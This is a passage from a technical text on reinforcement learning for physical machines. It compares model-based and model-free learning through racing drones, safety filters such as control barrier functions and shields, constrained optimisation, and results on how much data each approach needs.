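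The finished policy is a fixed program that engineers can test before release. If it completes three million independent simulated runs without a failure, they can conclude with about 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs, provided that the simulator is accurate and the runs resemble real use. They can test a planner with a frozen model in the same way, though each run takes more computing. An agent that keeps refitting its model after release is harder to test, because it will eventually make decisions with a model that nobody has examined.

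RMA combines this stability with adaptation. On the real robot, only the estimate $\hat z_t$ changes, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes as inference about current conditions rather than learning. Engineers can therefore test the adaptation in advance, for example by making the simulated ground slippery mid-run.

### The Swift racing drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) tested this approach against some of the best human drone pilots. Their drone, Swift, raced on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. A perception system estimated the drone's position and speed using only an onboard camera and motion sensors. A small policy network then combined this estimate with the position of the next gate and the previous command to produce thrust and rotation commands.

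PPO trained the policy on 100 simulated drones at a time. The policy earned reward for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and it lost 5 points for crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on a single workstation. The University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted* reports that this equals about a month of simulated flight.

Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone for about 50 seconds on the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They used these flights to build one statistical model of the errors in Swift's perception and another of the difference between simulated and real accelerations. Instead of randomising the drone's dynamics, they added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. Swift is model-free in the sense that its policy doesn't use a dynamics model,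 but its training depended on a simulator with a learned correction to the dynamics.

In June 2022 Swift raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week with drones of the same weight and power. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Part of its advantage was its reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 m/s, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220.

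Swift lost ten races, four after hitting its opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower. It therefore lost almost a third of all its races through collisions. Swift could not detect its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time even when it was comfortably ahead, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. A policy that takes such risks is acceptable in a sport but would be unfit to carry passengers.

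Swift's perception system also relied on the track looking as it had during training, and the University of Zurich reports that the drone failed when, for example, the room was too bright. Human pilots coped better with such changes and could often keep flying after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured the effect of changed conditions more directly in simulation. They compared Swift's method with an ordinary model-free policy, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a planner that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track under idealised physics, and the planner was the quickest. When the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, Swift's method still worked, but none of the alternatives finished a lap. The planner's failure supports the objection to relying on an inaccurate model, but domain randomisation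 failed too. Swift's method had the advantage of real data. With Swift's model of sensor noise, the alternatives did better but still did not complete the track reliably.

According to *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), reinforcement learning now consistently beats classical optimal control at drone racing. That comparison does not include planners that learn their models, so it does not show whether model-based or model-free learning is better.

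### Later drones and a wider range of conditions

In a commentary on Swift's results, summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology listed wind, changing light and other racing drones among the problems still to solve. He later worked on MonoRace, a system that won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that reached 100 kilometres an hour with one camera and no motion capture at any stage. The drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions, although the official results list no finishing time for either drone in the final.

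MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, so even at top speed the drone travels less than 6 centimetres between commands. Bahnam and colleagues relied on domain randomisation, and for most of their policies they varied most physical parameters by 40 or 50 per cent. In the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30 per cent band around the simulator's values, and the drone still finished. Wide randomisation therefore worked on a real drone here, although it failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests.

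In MonoRace, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not reproduce the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. For a safety-critical system, the crash rate matters more than lap time. The most dependable policy succeeded in 88 per cent of its 43 real flights, and the team attributes most of the failures to development or hardware problems.

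The drone also needed an explicit dynamics model. Violent manoeuvres pushed its accelerometer past its limit, which corrupted the drone's position estimate. Two of four flights with the policy that won the time trial crashed for this reason. The team then replaced the bad readings with accelerations predicted by a model of the drone, and the next three flights all succeeded. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a model-free policy can depend on a model elsewhere in the system.

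MonoRace had no way of detecting other drones, and when four raced at once it flew into one of them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated races between four copies of a policy that had trained alone, and found an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate. Training against a varied set of opponents halved collisions and added only 0.03 seconds to the average lap of about 5 seconds. The benefit shrank as conditions moved beyond what the new policies had practised. They completed about 90 per cent of the course with four drones, the most they had trained with, but only 56 per cent with eight.

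### Who has to do the modelling

Model-free learning still needs an accurate account of the dynamics, but whoever builds the simulator has to supply it. To train Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues had to simulate air forces, battery voltage and the quirks of the flight controller's software. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes building a simulation for each real task as traditionally costly and prone to gaps. World Labs has an interest in this claim because it is developing its own way of generating simulations, but the experience with racing drones is consistent with it.

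The range of conditions that designers choose for training also determines what the policy can handle. Suppose they train the braking car on roads that allow decelerations of 5 m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, the car could learn to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle, which is just enough distance to stop at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. More training over the same range would not help. Kumar and colleagues accept this limit and write that training should encompass whatever the robot will meet in the real world.

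A wide range does not guarantee success either. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a 19-kilogram two-legged robot, first with a 15-kilogram load and then on slippery ground. The table gives the share of simulated ten-second segments that each method completed without failure.

| Method | Heavy load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation, excluding both conditions | 3% | 54% |
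| Wide randomisation, including both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with the wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator refitted for mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Policy retrained in a refitted dynamics model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation scored zero because it made the robot walk in a deep crouch, on its knees. This gait was stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure. RMA did much better and came close to the best method on slippery ground, but its results with the heavy load varied widely between training runs.

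### What it costs to refit a simulator

Supporters reply that engineers can correct a simulator with data from the field, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with 50 seconds of flight. But those flights also needed a motion-capture system around the track, which is practical in a hangar but not along a public road.

Refitting a simulator also depends on adjusting the right parameters. When Dai and colleagues fitted the simulator's mass and friction to recorded data, they estimated the friction of the slippery ground at 0.89, when the true value was 0.25. The policy trained with that estimate failed in every segment. Their own method avoids this problem by refitting a learned dynamics model of the whole robot and training the policy inside it with PPO. This is model-based learning, and it brings back the problem of accumulating errors. In a separate simulated test, success on slippery ground fell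 from 94 to 13 per cent when they lengthened the predicted trajectories from 100 steps to 1,000.

On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial, both with the load and on an oiled surface. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. Each adaptation took about 30 minutes of real walking. The robot walked with 20 different policies because a model trained on data from only one had predicted stable walking for another policy that made the robot fall immediately. Retraining and testing take more time, during which the machine has to stop or keep running the old policy.

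The machine also has to collect the 30 minutes of data in conditions it cannot yet handle. Kumar and colleagues avoided field data because of this danger. Dai and colleagues limited the risk by collecting data with policies that kept the robot controllable, and they name safer data collection as a goal for future work.

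## The case for a separate safety filter

A robot that has to collect data in conditions it cannot yet handle needs something besides its policy to keep it from falling. Many control engineers would give this task to a safety filter outside the learner. They argue that a filter makes safety independent of what the agent has learned, so that engineers can choose between model-based and model-free learning on performance alone. But a change in the environment can make the filter's predictions wrong too.

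### Model-free learning with a safety budget

Designers usually give a model-free agent its safety constraint through a constrained Markov decision process. They define a cost $c(s,a)$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

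This constraint limits only the average. If the budget is 0.001 collisions per trip, a fleet that makes a million trips a day can crash a thousand times a day and still satisfy it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that such formulations permit rare catastrophic failures, and requires the probability of failure in safety-critical systems to be exactly zero.

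Many methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works like the fixed collision penalty discussed earlier except that the agent adjusts it during learning. If the current policy has an average cost of $C$, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation. Take the gap in traffic that saves 2 points and carries a 1 per cent risk of collision. The agent keeps taking the gap until the price of a collision passes 200. Since the price rises only while the policy exceeds its budget, the agent has to cause collisions in order to learn what they should cost.

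The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) also lags behind the agent's behaviour. It keeps rising while violations exceed the allowed level, so by the time the policy complies, the weight may be high enough to make it overcautious. The weight then falls until violations return. Researchers are still working on these oscillations, for example in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several remedies on eight simulated tasks. In the more complex tasks, the plain Lagrangian method severely violated its safety limits, and several alternatives became too cautious to perform well. The paper's own method avoided both faults, though the paper claims only that it reduces violations during training, not that it eliminates them.

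Theorists have extended constrained learning to environments that change. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) limits the total change in rewards, safety scores and transition probabilities to a variation budget $B$. Its model-free algorithm targets slightly more safety than the constraint requires and resets its value estimates at regular intervals to limit the influence of old data. Over $K$ episodes, the algorithm's dynamic regret grows no faster than roughly $K^{4/5}B^{1/3}$, and its total expected violation is zero once $K$ is large enough. Under somewhat different assumptions, a model-based algorithm by Ding and Lavaei has a slower-growing regret bound of $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$, but its violation bound also grows at that rate.

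The guarantee of zero violation is weaker than it seems. Wei and colleagues add up the expected shortfall in safety over all episodes, so very safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. The theorem also requires an enormous number of episodes, about $10^{56}$ for a problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, in which some policy beats the safety requirement by one point. Such constants are often far larger than practice requires, but no real machine could complete enough episodes for the theorem to apply.

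The constraint can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods fix their constraints at design time and assume they stay valid after deployment. For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, a rule to start braking 25 metres from an obstacle prevents collisions on a dry road but not on a wet one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) found that under strong change, fixed constraints reduced violations compared with no constraints but left the agent vulnerable, and constraints that adapted to current and predicted conditions did better.

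### Model-based learning with a margin of error

Schoellig and colleagues, who list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free learning, credit some learned models with probabilistic ones. The model has to supply an error range with each prediction, and the planner has to keep the whole range within the limits. Engineers write this as a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(s,a) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - p$$

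Here $g$ is the margin of safety and $p$ is the acceptable probability of breaking the limit. If a model predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres and its error range extends to 28, the planner brakes as if it needed 28 metres. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its 98 per cent ranges contain the outcome 98 per cent of the time.

A chance constraint often applies to each step separately, so it can also be weaker than it looks. If the chance of a violation at each step is $p = 0.02$ and errors are independent, a car that makes ten decisions a second could have an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation in ten seconds. Supporters of filters want a limit that holds at every step.

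### How a filter decides

A safety filter must do more than prevent immediate collisions. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 10 metres away has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. Engineers therefore look for a control-invariant set, a set of states in which the system can always remain by choosing suitable actions. The filter must keep the system inside a control-invariant set that contains no failure states.

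A control barrier function describes the set with a single number $h(s)$, which is negative outside it and zero or more inside. For the car on a dry road, $h$ can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

$$h(s) = x - \frac{v^2}{16}$$

where $x$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ is the speed, and 16 is twice the dry-road deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The filter approves an action that leads to state $s'$ if

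$$h(s') \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

An action may use up at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining margin $h$. If $h$ starts at zero or above and every action meets this condition, $h$ never becomes negative.

Suppose the car is 26 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake with any force up to its limit, and updates its controls ten times a second. With $\kappa = 0.5$, one decision goes as follows:

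1. The learner proposes carrying on without braking.
2. The filter predicts that the car will then be 24 metres away, still at 20 m/s.
3. The margin would fall from 1 metre to −1, but the condition requires at least 0.5, so the filter rejects the action.
4. The filter substitutes the closest action that meets the condition, which is to brake at about 6 metres per second squared.

At a steady 20 m/s the margin shrinks by 2 metres per step, so the filter first intervenes when the margin falls below $2/\kappa$. That point is 27 metres from the obstacle with $\kappa = 1$, 29 metres with $\kappa = 0.5$, and 45 metres with $\kappa = 0.1$. A smaller $\kappa$ gives earlier and gentler corrections.

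A designer can write down $h$ for a car with two state variables, but not for most machines. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set by working backwards from the failures over a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Barrier functions need less computation but, as Schoellig and colleagues note, generally cover only part of the true safe set, so the filter also blocks some safe actions.

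A predictive filter avoids computing the whole set by searching at each step for a backup trajectory that starts with the proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the car could carry on for one more step and still stop in time, the filter approves the action. Otherwise it adjusts the action or hands over to a backup controller, which in this case brakes fully. Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a filter a shield, especially when it works on a finite set of states.

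### Does a filter hold back learning?

An agent learns from the consequences of its actions, so a filter that keeps replacing them might hold it back. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not reduce the performance the agent can eventually reach. Their perfect filter $\phi$ replaces an action only if it could take the system out of the largest control-invariant safe set. The learner then experiences modified dynamics:

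$$P_{\phi}(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big)$$

The environment with the filter is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary processes converges in it. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever actions the learner proposes. Because the filter doesn't change safe actions, the learner can still use every safe policy, and the best policy with the filter achieves as much reward as the best safe policy without it.

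The theorem covers both model-based and model-free algorithms, which supports the claim that the choice of learner is about performance. It assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It also assumes that the dynamics and rewards do not change, so it does not cover a road that becomes wet.

The result also applies only to a policy that keeps its filter. If the filter turns both "carry on" and "brake" into the same braking command, the two actions earn the same reward, so training does not favor braking. A car trained this way may never learn to brake for obstacles and could hit one if the filter later fails.

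Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. A small wheeled vehicle had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. They first learned a fallback policy and a safety value function, then compared two filters built from them. One accepted or rejected each proposed action based on its stored safety value. The other simulated the action, followed by the fallback policy, and allowed it only if the vehicle could reach a safe stop.

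Over five training runs per task, the filter that simulated ahead had no violations. The filter that used stored values had some, though fewer than an unfiltered agent or constrained policy optimization, a standard method for constrained Markov decision processes. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as the others. The first filter's record may not carry over to a real vehicle, because it made its predictions with a simulator of a simulated task, and a filter on a real vehicle has no such exact model.

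### When the filter blocks the learned route

A safety filter can prevent collisions but still leave an agent stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then placed new obstacles on its route. Without a shield, the agent hit them. A basic shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop prevented the collision, but the agent then stayed in front of the obstacles indefinitely.

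Jin and colleagues' own shield uses the agent's model to plan a detour. It checks whether the agent's preferred moves are safe for the $N$ steps after the current one. If they are not, the shield copies the agent's action values for nearby states and updates the copy on simulated steps, correcting every unsafe move as it would in reality. The agent uses the copy to choose its next move, and the shield checks that move again before the agent makes it. Safety depends on this final check, so errors in the learned model can delay the agent but cannot cause a collision.

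The table gives the average number of steps each method took, relative to the shortest safe route. In the second task, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third step.

| Method | New obstacles | Gate that opens late |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | collides | collides |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Basic shield | stuck | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | stuck | 1.073 |
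| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 |

With $N=1$, the agent came within about 6 per cent of the best route in both tasks without retraining. The basic shield did best at the gate only because waiting happened to be the right choice. A purely model-free agent behind the same final check would have had to find the new route by taking real steps, so the choice of learner still affected how well the system recovered from the change.

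These tests provide much less evidence about whether a filter stays safe after a change. Jin and colleagues assume that a correct safety controller is available, so their shield was already given the locations of the new obstacles. They also expect difficulty with moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of either grid, and a shield with a hard guarantee has to treat all of them as occupied.

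### Filters built on learned models

Where nobody knows the dynamics exactly, a filter can use a learned model and allow for its errors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error ranges from past mistakes. At each step they compare the predicted barrier value with the true one and record the error. If 98 per cent of past errors are smaller than $S$, the filter requires

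$$h(\hat{s}') \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s) + S$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted next state. The method also adjusts the percentile as it goes, so that the margin tends to widen after an error larger than expected.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Each began with a wrong model, and the cart's assumed mass was 50 per cent too high. Over 100 repetitions, the cart always stayed within its limits throughout training, and the drone did so in 98 per cent of them. With the same barrier condition but no margin $S$, the cart stayed within its limits in 19 per cent of repetitions and the drone in none. The violations took the systems less than 2 per cent beyond their limits on average, so a modest margin was enough to prevent nearly all of them. The physics did not change during these tests, and a later change could leave the margin too small.

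Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter itself from trajectories predicted by an ensemble model. They train it to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. As the agent collects more data, the model becomes reliable over a larger region and the filter becomes less strict.

On a simulated cart and a two-legged walker, the method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that learns how heavily to penalize constraint violations. On the cart, it had at most one failure per training run. However, a similar model-based agent without a filter consistently earned more reward, and the filter's permitted region expanded less readily on the walker, which has 17 state variables. The method needs an initial set of recorded data. It guards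 against unfamiliar conditions by using disagreement among the networks in its ensemble, so it would not help on a wet road that none of the networks can distinguish from a dry one.

### A dry-road filter in the rain

From 20 m/s, the braking car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one, where it decelerates at only 4 m/s². A dry-road filter with $\kappa = 0.5$ lets the car continue until it is 29 metres from the obstacle. In the rain, the last safe place to brake was 21 metres earlier, so for about a second the filter approves actions when a collision is already unavoidable. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from 29 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

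Only the learner could have prevented this collision, so the choice of learner matters for safety again once the filter's model is wrong. If a model-based agent had already measured the lower grip and started braking 50 metres away, the filter would have allowed it, because braking early is also safe on a dry road. An agent that had learned to rely on the filter would not have braked early.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a wrong assumption about grip affects a safety filter, using a simulated car near the limit of its tyres. The filter had to keep the car on the track while a deliberately overaggressive controller drove it. Without a filter, the car left the track in every trial. One filter always assumed a friction coefficient of 0.92, and another received the true coefficient as an input.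 A coefficient of 0.4 allows a deceleration of about 4 metres per second squared, as on the wet road above. The table gives the share of trials in which the car left the track.

| True friction | Filter built for 0.92 | Filter given the true friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 33% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 57% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 0% |

The filter that took friction as an input was also at most about 2 per cent slower than filters built for each surface, but it needed a good estimate of friction. With a true friction of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 did no harm, errors of 0.2 in either direction caused failures in roughly 40 per cent of trials, and errors of 0.3 caused failures in about 90 per cent. On a more slippery surface, with a true friction of 0.72, overestimates were much worse than underestimates. The car left the track in 73 per cent of trials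 when the filter was given an estimate of 0.92 and in 17 per cent when it was given 0.52.

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car's centre of gravity within the boundaries in every session. Every session was on dry pavement, and the assumed friction was within 0.12 of the true value. The results are therefore good evidence that the filter works on a familiar surface, but they don't show whether it works in rain.

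### Assuming the worst

Supporters of filters reply that designers can plan for the worst conditions the machine may meet. A braking filter that always assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² is safe in both dry and wet weather. At 20 m/s, it makes the car start braking at least 50 metres from an obstacle, twice as far as necessary on a dry road. If a film of water could reduce the deceleration to 2 m/s², the filter would have to make the car start braking at least 100 metres away, even on dry roads.

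For some tasks, no single assumption is cautious in every respect. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, a filter that underestimated the grip made corrections that could themselves take the car off the track. They also tested a filter that had to be safe for every friction value within 10 per cent of the estimate. It prevented all violations, but at a friction of 0.6 it reduced the average speed from 9.5 to 8.7 m/s.

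*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a worst-case filter can perform. In its simulations, a quadrotor had to descend through five narrow gates while the wind reversed without warning and an unknown load increased its mass by 30 per cent. The table gives results from 26 starting positions.

| Filter | Avoided all obstacles | Reached the goal | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
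| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three existing adaptive filters | 62–88% | 92–100% | 62–88% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case filter avoided the obstacles only by making the drone climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never return. A better design might have done more, but the result shows that a machine can have a perfect safety record without doing its job.

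### Estimating the conditions during operation

LBA-CBF, the filter that AL-Sunni and colleagues propose, searches for a model that fits current conditions. In the simulation it carried 11,341 candidate models with different winds, drag and loads. At every step, each candidate $j$ predicts the state that has just occurred, and the filter adds up its squared errors over the last $W$ steps:

$$E_j = \sum_{i=k-W+1}^{k} \big\lVert s_i - \hat{s}_i^{\,j} \big\rVert^2$$

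The filter keeps the candidate model with the lowest error and any others whose error is within a chosen tolerance of that minimum, then approves only actions that meet the barrier condition under every model it keeps. It uses only the best model if the tolerance is zero and becomes a worst-case filter over all the candidates if the tolerance is very large. With $W = 5$, data from before a change drops out after a tenth of a second.

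A larger tolerance kept the drone farther from obstacles. On a set of varied courses, its typical closest approach was 17 centimetres with zero tolerance and 27 centimetres with the largest value tested. In flights of a real miniature drone past an obstacle in artificial wind, the filter kept the drone clear in all eight, whereas a fixed-model filter let it cross the safety boundary in six of eight. The simulated comparison somewhat favours LBA-CBF, because its candidates included the load's effect on the controls and the rival adaptive filters did not model it explicitly.

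AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the method is safe if the candidates always include one that does not overestimate safety, the filter keeps that candidate, and some available action meets the condition. If an action takes several steps to affect the margin, a change must also not by itself break the intermediate conditions. The controller cannot check during operation whether it has kept a suitable candidate, and there may be no acceptable action. When there was none in the simulations, the software carried out the original, unfiltered command, and every collision under the rival adaptive filters happened after this occurred.

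The braking car could easily reach such a moment. A filter that starts from the dry-road estimate, with $\kappa = 0.5$, first brakes 29 metres from the obstacle and can't measure the grip until then. If the road is wet, the car can no longer stop in time, even with a correct estimate. To be safe, the filter would have to assume a wet road until a firm test of the brakes or another sensor showed otherwise, and the car would lose some time on every dry day.

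Recomputing the safe set after a change has a similar gap. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) shows how to update a reachability filter during operation, but its method does not guarantee safety during the update if conditions have become more dangerous. The method suits environments that change occasionally and then settle, rather than ones that drift continuously.

### The same choice inside the filter

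Designers must choose how a safety filter represents the dynamics, and their options resemble those for the learner. Like a finished model-free policy, a safety value function computed for one level of friction is quick to consult but must be recomputed to account for rain. Sahin and colleagues' filter, which takes friction as an input, is closer to rapid motor adaptation because it is prepared in advance for a range of conditions and needs an estimate of the current one. AL-Sunni and colleagues keep explicit models and switch between them, as a model-based agent might.

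The filter's model is often easier to build than the learner's. To prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, the filter needs a deceleration that the car can always achieve, but it does not have to predict rewards or find the fastest route. Engineers can also test a fixed filter separately from a policy that keeps changing, which makes approval simpler. If the filter's assumptions are cautious enough for all the conditions the machine will meet, and the resulting delays are acceptable, engineers can use the filter with either a model-based or a model-free learner and choose between them on performance.

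Outside those conditions, safety depends partly on how the learner acts without the filter's help. A designer who cannot bound the change in advance therefore has reason to prefer a learner that detects lower grip and slows down before the filter intervenes, and to train it not to rely on the filter for braking.

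## How much data and computing each approach needs

Practitioners have long expected model-based agents to need less data than model-free ones but to perform worse in the end, because their models are never quite right. If model-based agents do need less data, that is a strong reason to learn a model wherever trials are dangerous. In theory, they need less when designers know something about the structure of the dynamics. The rule is now harder to apply in deep learning, because some of the best model-free agents also learn to predict their environment.

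### The linear quadratic regulator

Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a standard control problem that is simple enough to analyse exactly. The state $x_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as positions and speeds. The next state depends linearly on the current state and the control input $u_t$, plus random noise $w_t$:

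$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Each step has a penalty that grows with the squares of the control effort and the deviation from a target. Engineers use this description to keep a drone hovering or a car at a steady speed, where small deviations behave almost linearly.

The first task is to estimate the value function of a fixed controller, $u = Kx$, from a single run of $T$ steps. That value function is $x^{\top} P x$ up to a constant factor, so the learner only has to find the matrix $P$.

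The model-based method, which Tu and Recht call the plug-in estimator, first estimates how the controlled system moves. It looks for the matrix $\hat L$ that best predicts each next state as $\hat L x_t$. It then treats $\hat L$ as correct and solves the Bellman equation, which here takes the form

$$P = \hat L^{\top} P \hat L + Q + K^{\top} R K$$

where $Q$ and $R$ set the cost of deviations and of effort. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), skips the dynamics. It writes the value as a weighted sum of all the products of two state variables. It then looks for weights that make each state's value match the cost of the step plus the value of the next state.

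For one family of systems, Tu and Recht derived the expected squared error of each estimate when $T$ is large:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat P_{\text{plug-in}} - P \rVert^2 = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{T}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat P_{\text{LSTD}} - P \rVert^2 = \Omega\!\left(\frac{n^3}{T}\right)$$

The first expression is an upper bound and the second is a lower bound, so the model-free error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on $n^2$ for this family by more than a constant factor.

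Counting equations gives a rough explanation. Each transition reveals all $n$ entries of the next state, so the plug-in method gains $n$ equations for the $n^2$ entries of $\hat L$. LSTD gains only one equation per transition for its $n(n+1)/2$ weights. The table shows the fewest transitions that could determine each answer without noise, followed by the error terms from the theorem.

| State variables | Fewest transitions, plug-in | Fewest transitions, LSTD | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
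|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the plug-in method needs 1,000 steps for acceptable accuracy with 10 state variables, and the hidden constants are equal, LSTD would need 10,000. With 100 state variables, the plug-in method would need 100,000 steps and LSTD would need 10 million. A machine that records 100 steps a second would take about 17 minutes to collect the data for the plug-in method and 28 hours for LSTD.

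The system's stability can matter more than the choice of method. Both errors contain the factor $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)^3$, where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, limits how slowly a disturbance dies away. Raising $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this factor by about a thousand.

Tu and Recht also compared ways of finding a good controller, in a special case where the control input is not penalized and can cancel the state entirely. After $N$ runs with $d$ control inputs, the excess cost of the model-based method shrinks in proportion to $nd/N$. The model-free method is policy gradient, the family that includes actor-critic algorithms, and its performance depends on how accurate its critic is. Without a useful critic, it needs roughly 10,000 times as many runs as the model-based method when $n = 10$, $d = 5$ and each run has 10 steps. It needs 100 times as many if the critic is the exact value function,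 and 5 times as many if the critic gives exactly how much better each action is than the policy's average. These figures ignore constants, and a real agent would also have to learn its critic from data.

All these results assume that the dynamics are linear and fixed, that this linearity is known in advance, and that the amount of data grows without limit. If the system is not linear, as when tyres lose their grip, the plug-in estimate converges to a wrong answer, and more data does not correct it. LSTD with the same products of state variables as features has a similar problem, because it assumes a quadratic value function.

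### Factored problems

The gap can be much larger when the state has many components. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied factored problems, in which each component's next condition depends on the current conditions of only a few components. A machine with 20 components, each in one of four conditions, has about a trillion possible states. If each component's next condition depends on the current condition of one component, a model needs only $20 \times 4 \times 4 = 320$ probabilities per action at each time step.

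Sun and colleagues constructed a family of problems with $H$ steps per episode and a total reward of at most one point. A model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with $H$. Any algorithm that is model-free by their definition needs a number of episodes that grows like $2^H$. With substantially fewer episodes, it has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem in the family, of finishing more than half a point below the best policy. $2^H$ is about a million for $H = 20$ and about a trillion for $H = 40$.

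The gap arises because a value function can hide the structure of the dynamics. Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that has access to a state only through the scores that a given set of candidate value functions or policies assigns to it. Even if a state's components evolve almost separately, future reward can depend on them jointly. States that differ in an important component may then get the same scores, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. A model-based learner observes the components directly and can check its predictions for each one.

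The result depends heavily on that definition. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the state and avoid the bound. A deep network that can represent many different functions of raw sensor readings may be closer to this richer case, so the theorem does not prove that deep model-free agents must fail. The model-based learner also starts with more knowledge, since it is given which components influence which, and its set of candidate models must include the true one. It may also need a great deal of computing to save data, because Sun and colleagues' general algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation.

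### Witness rank and Bellman rank

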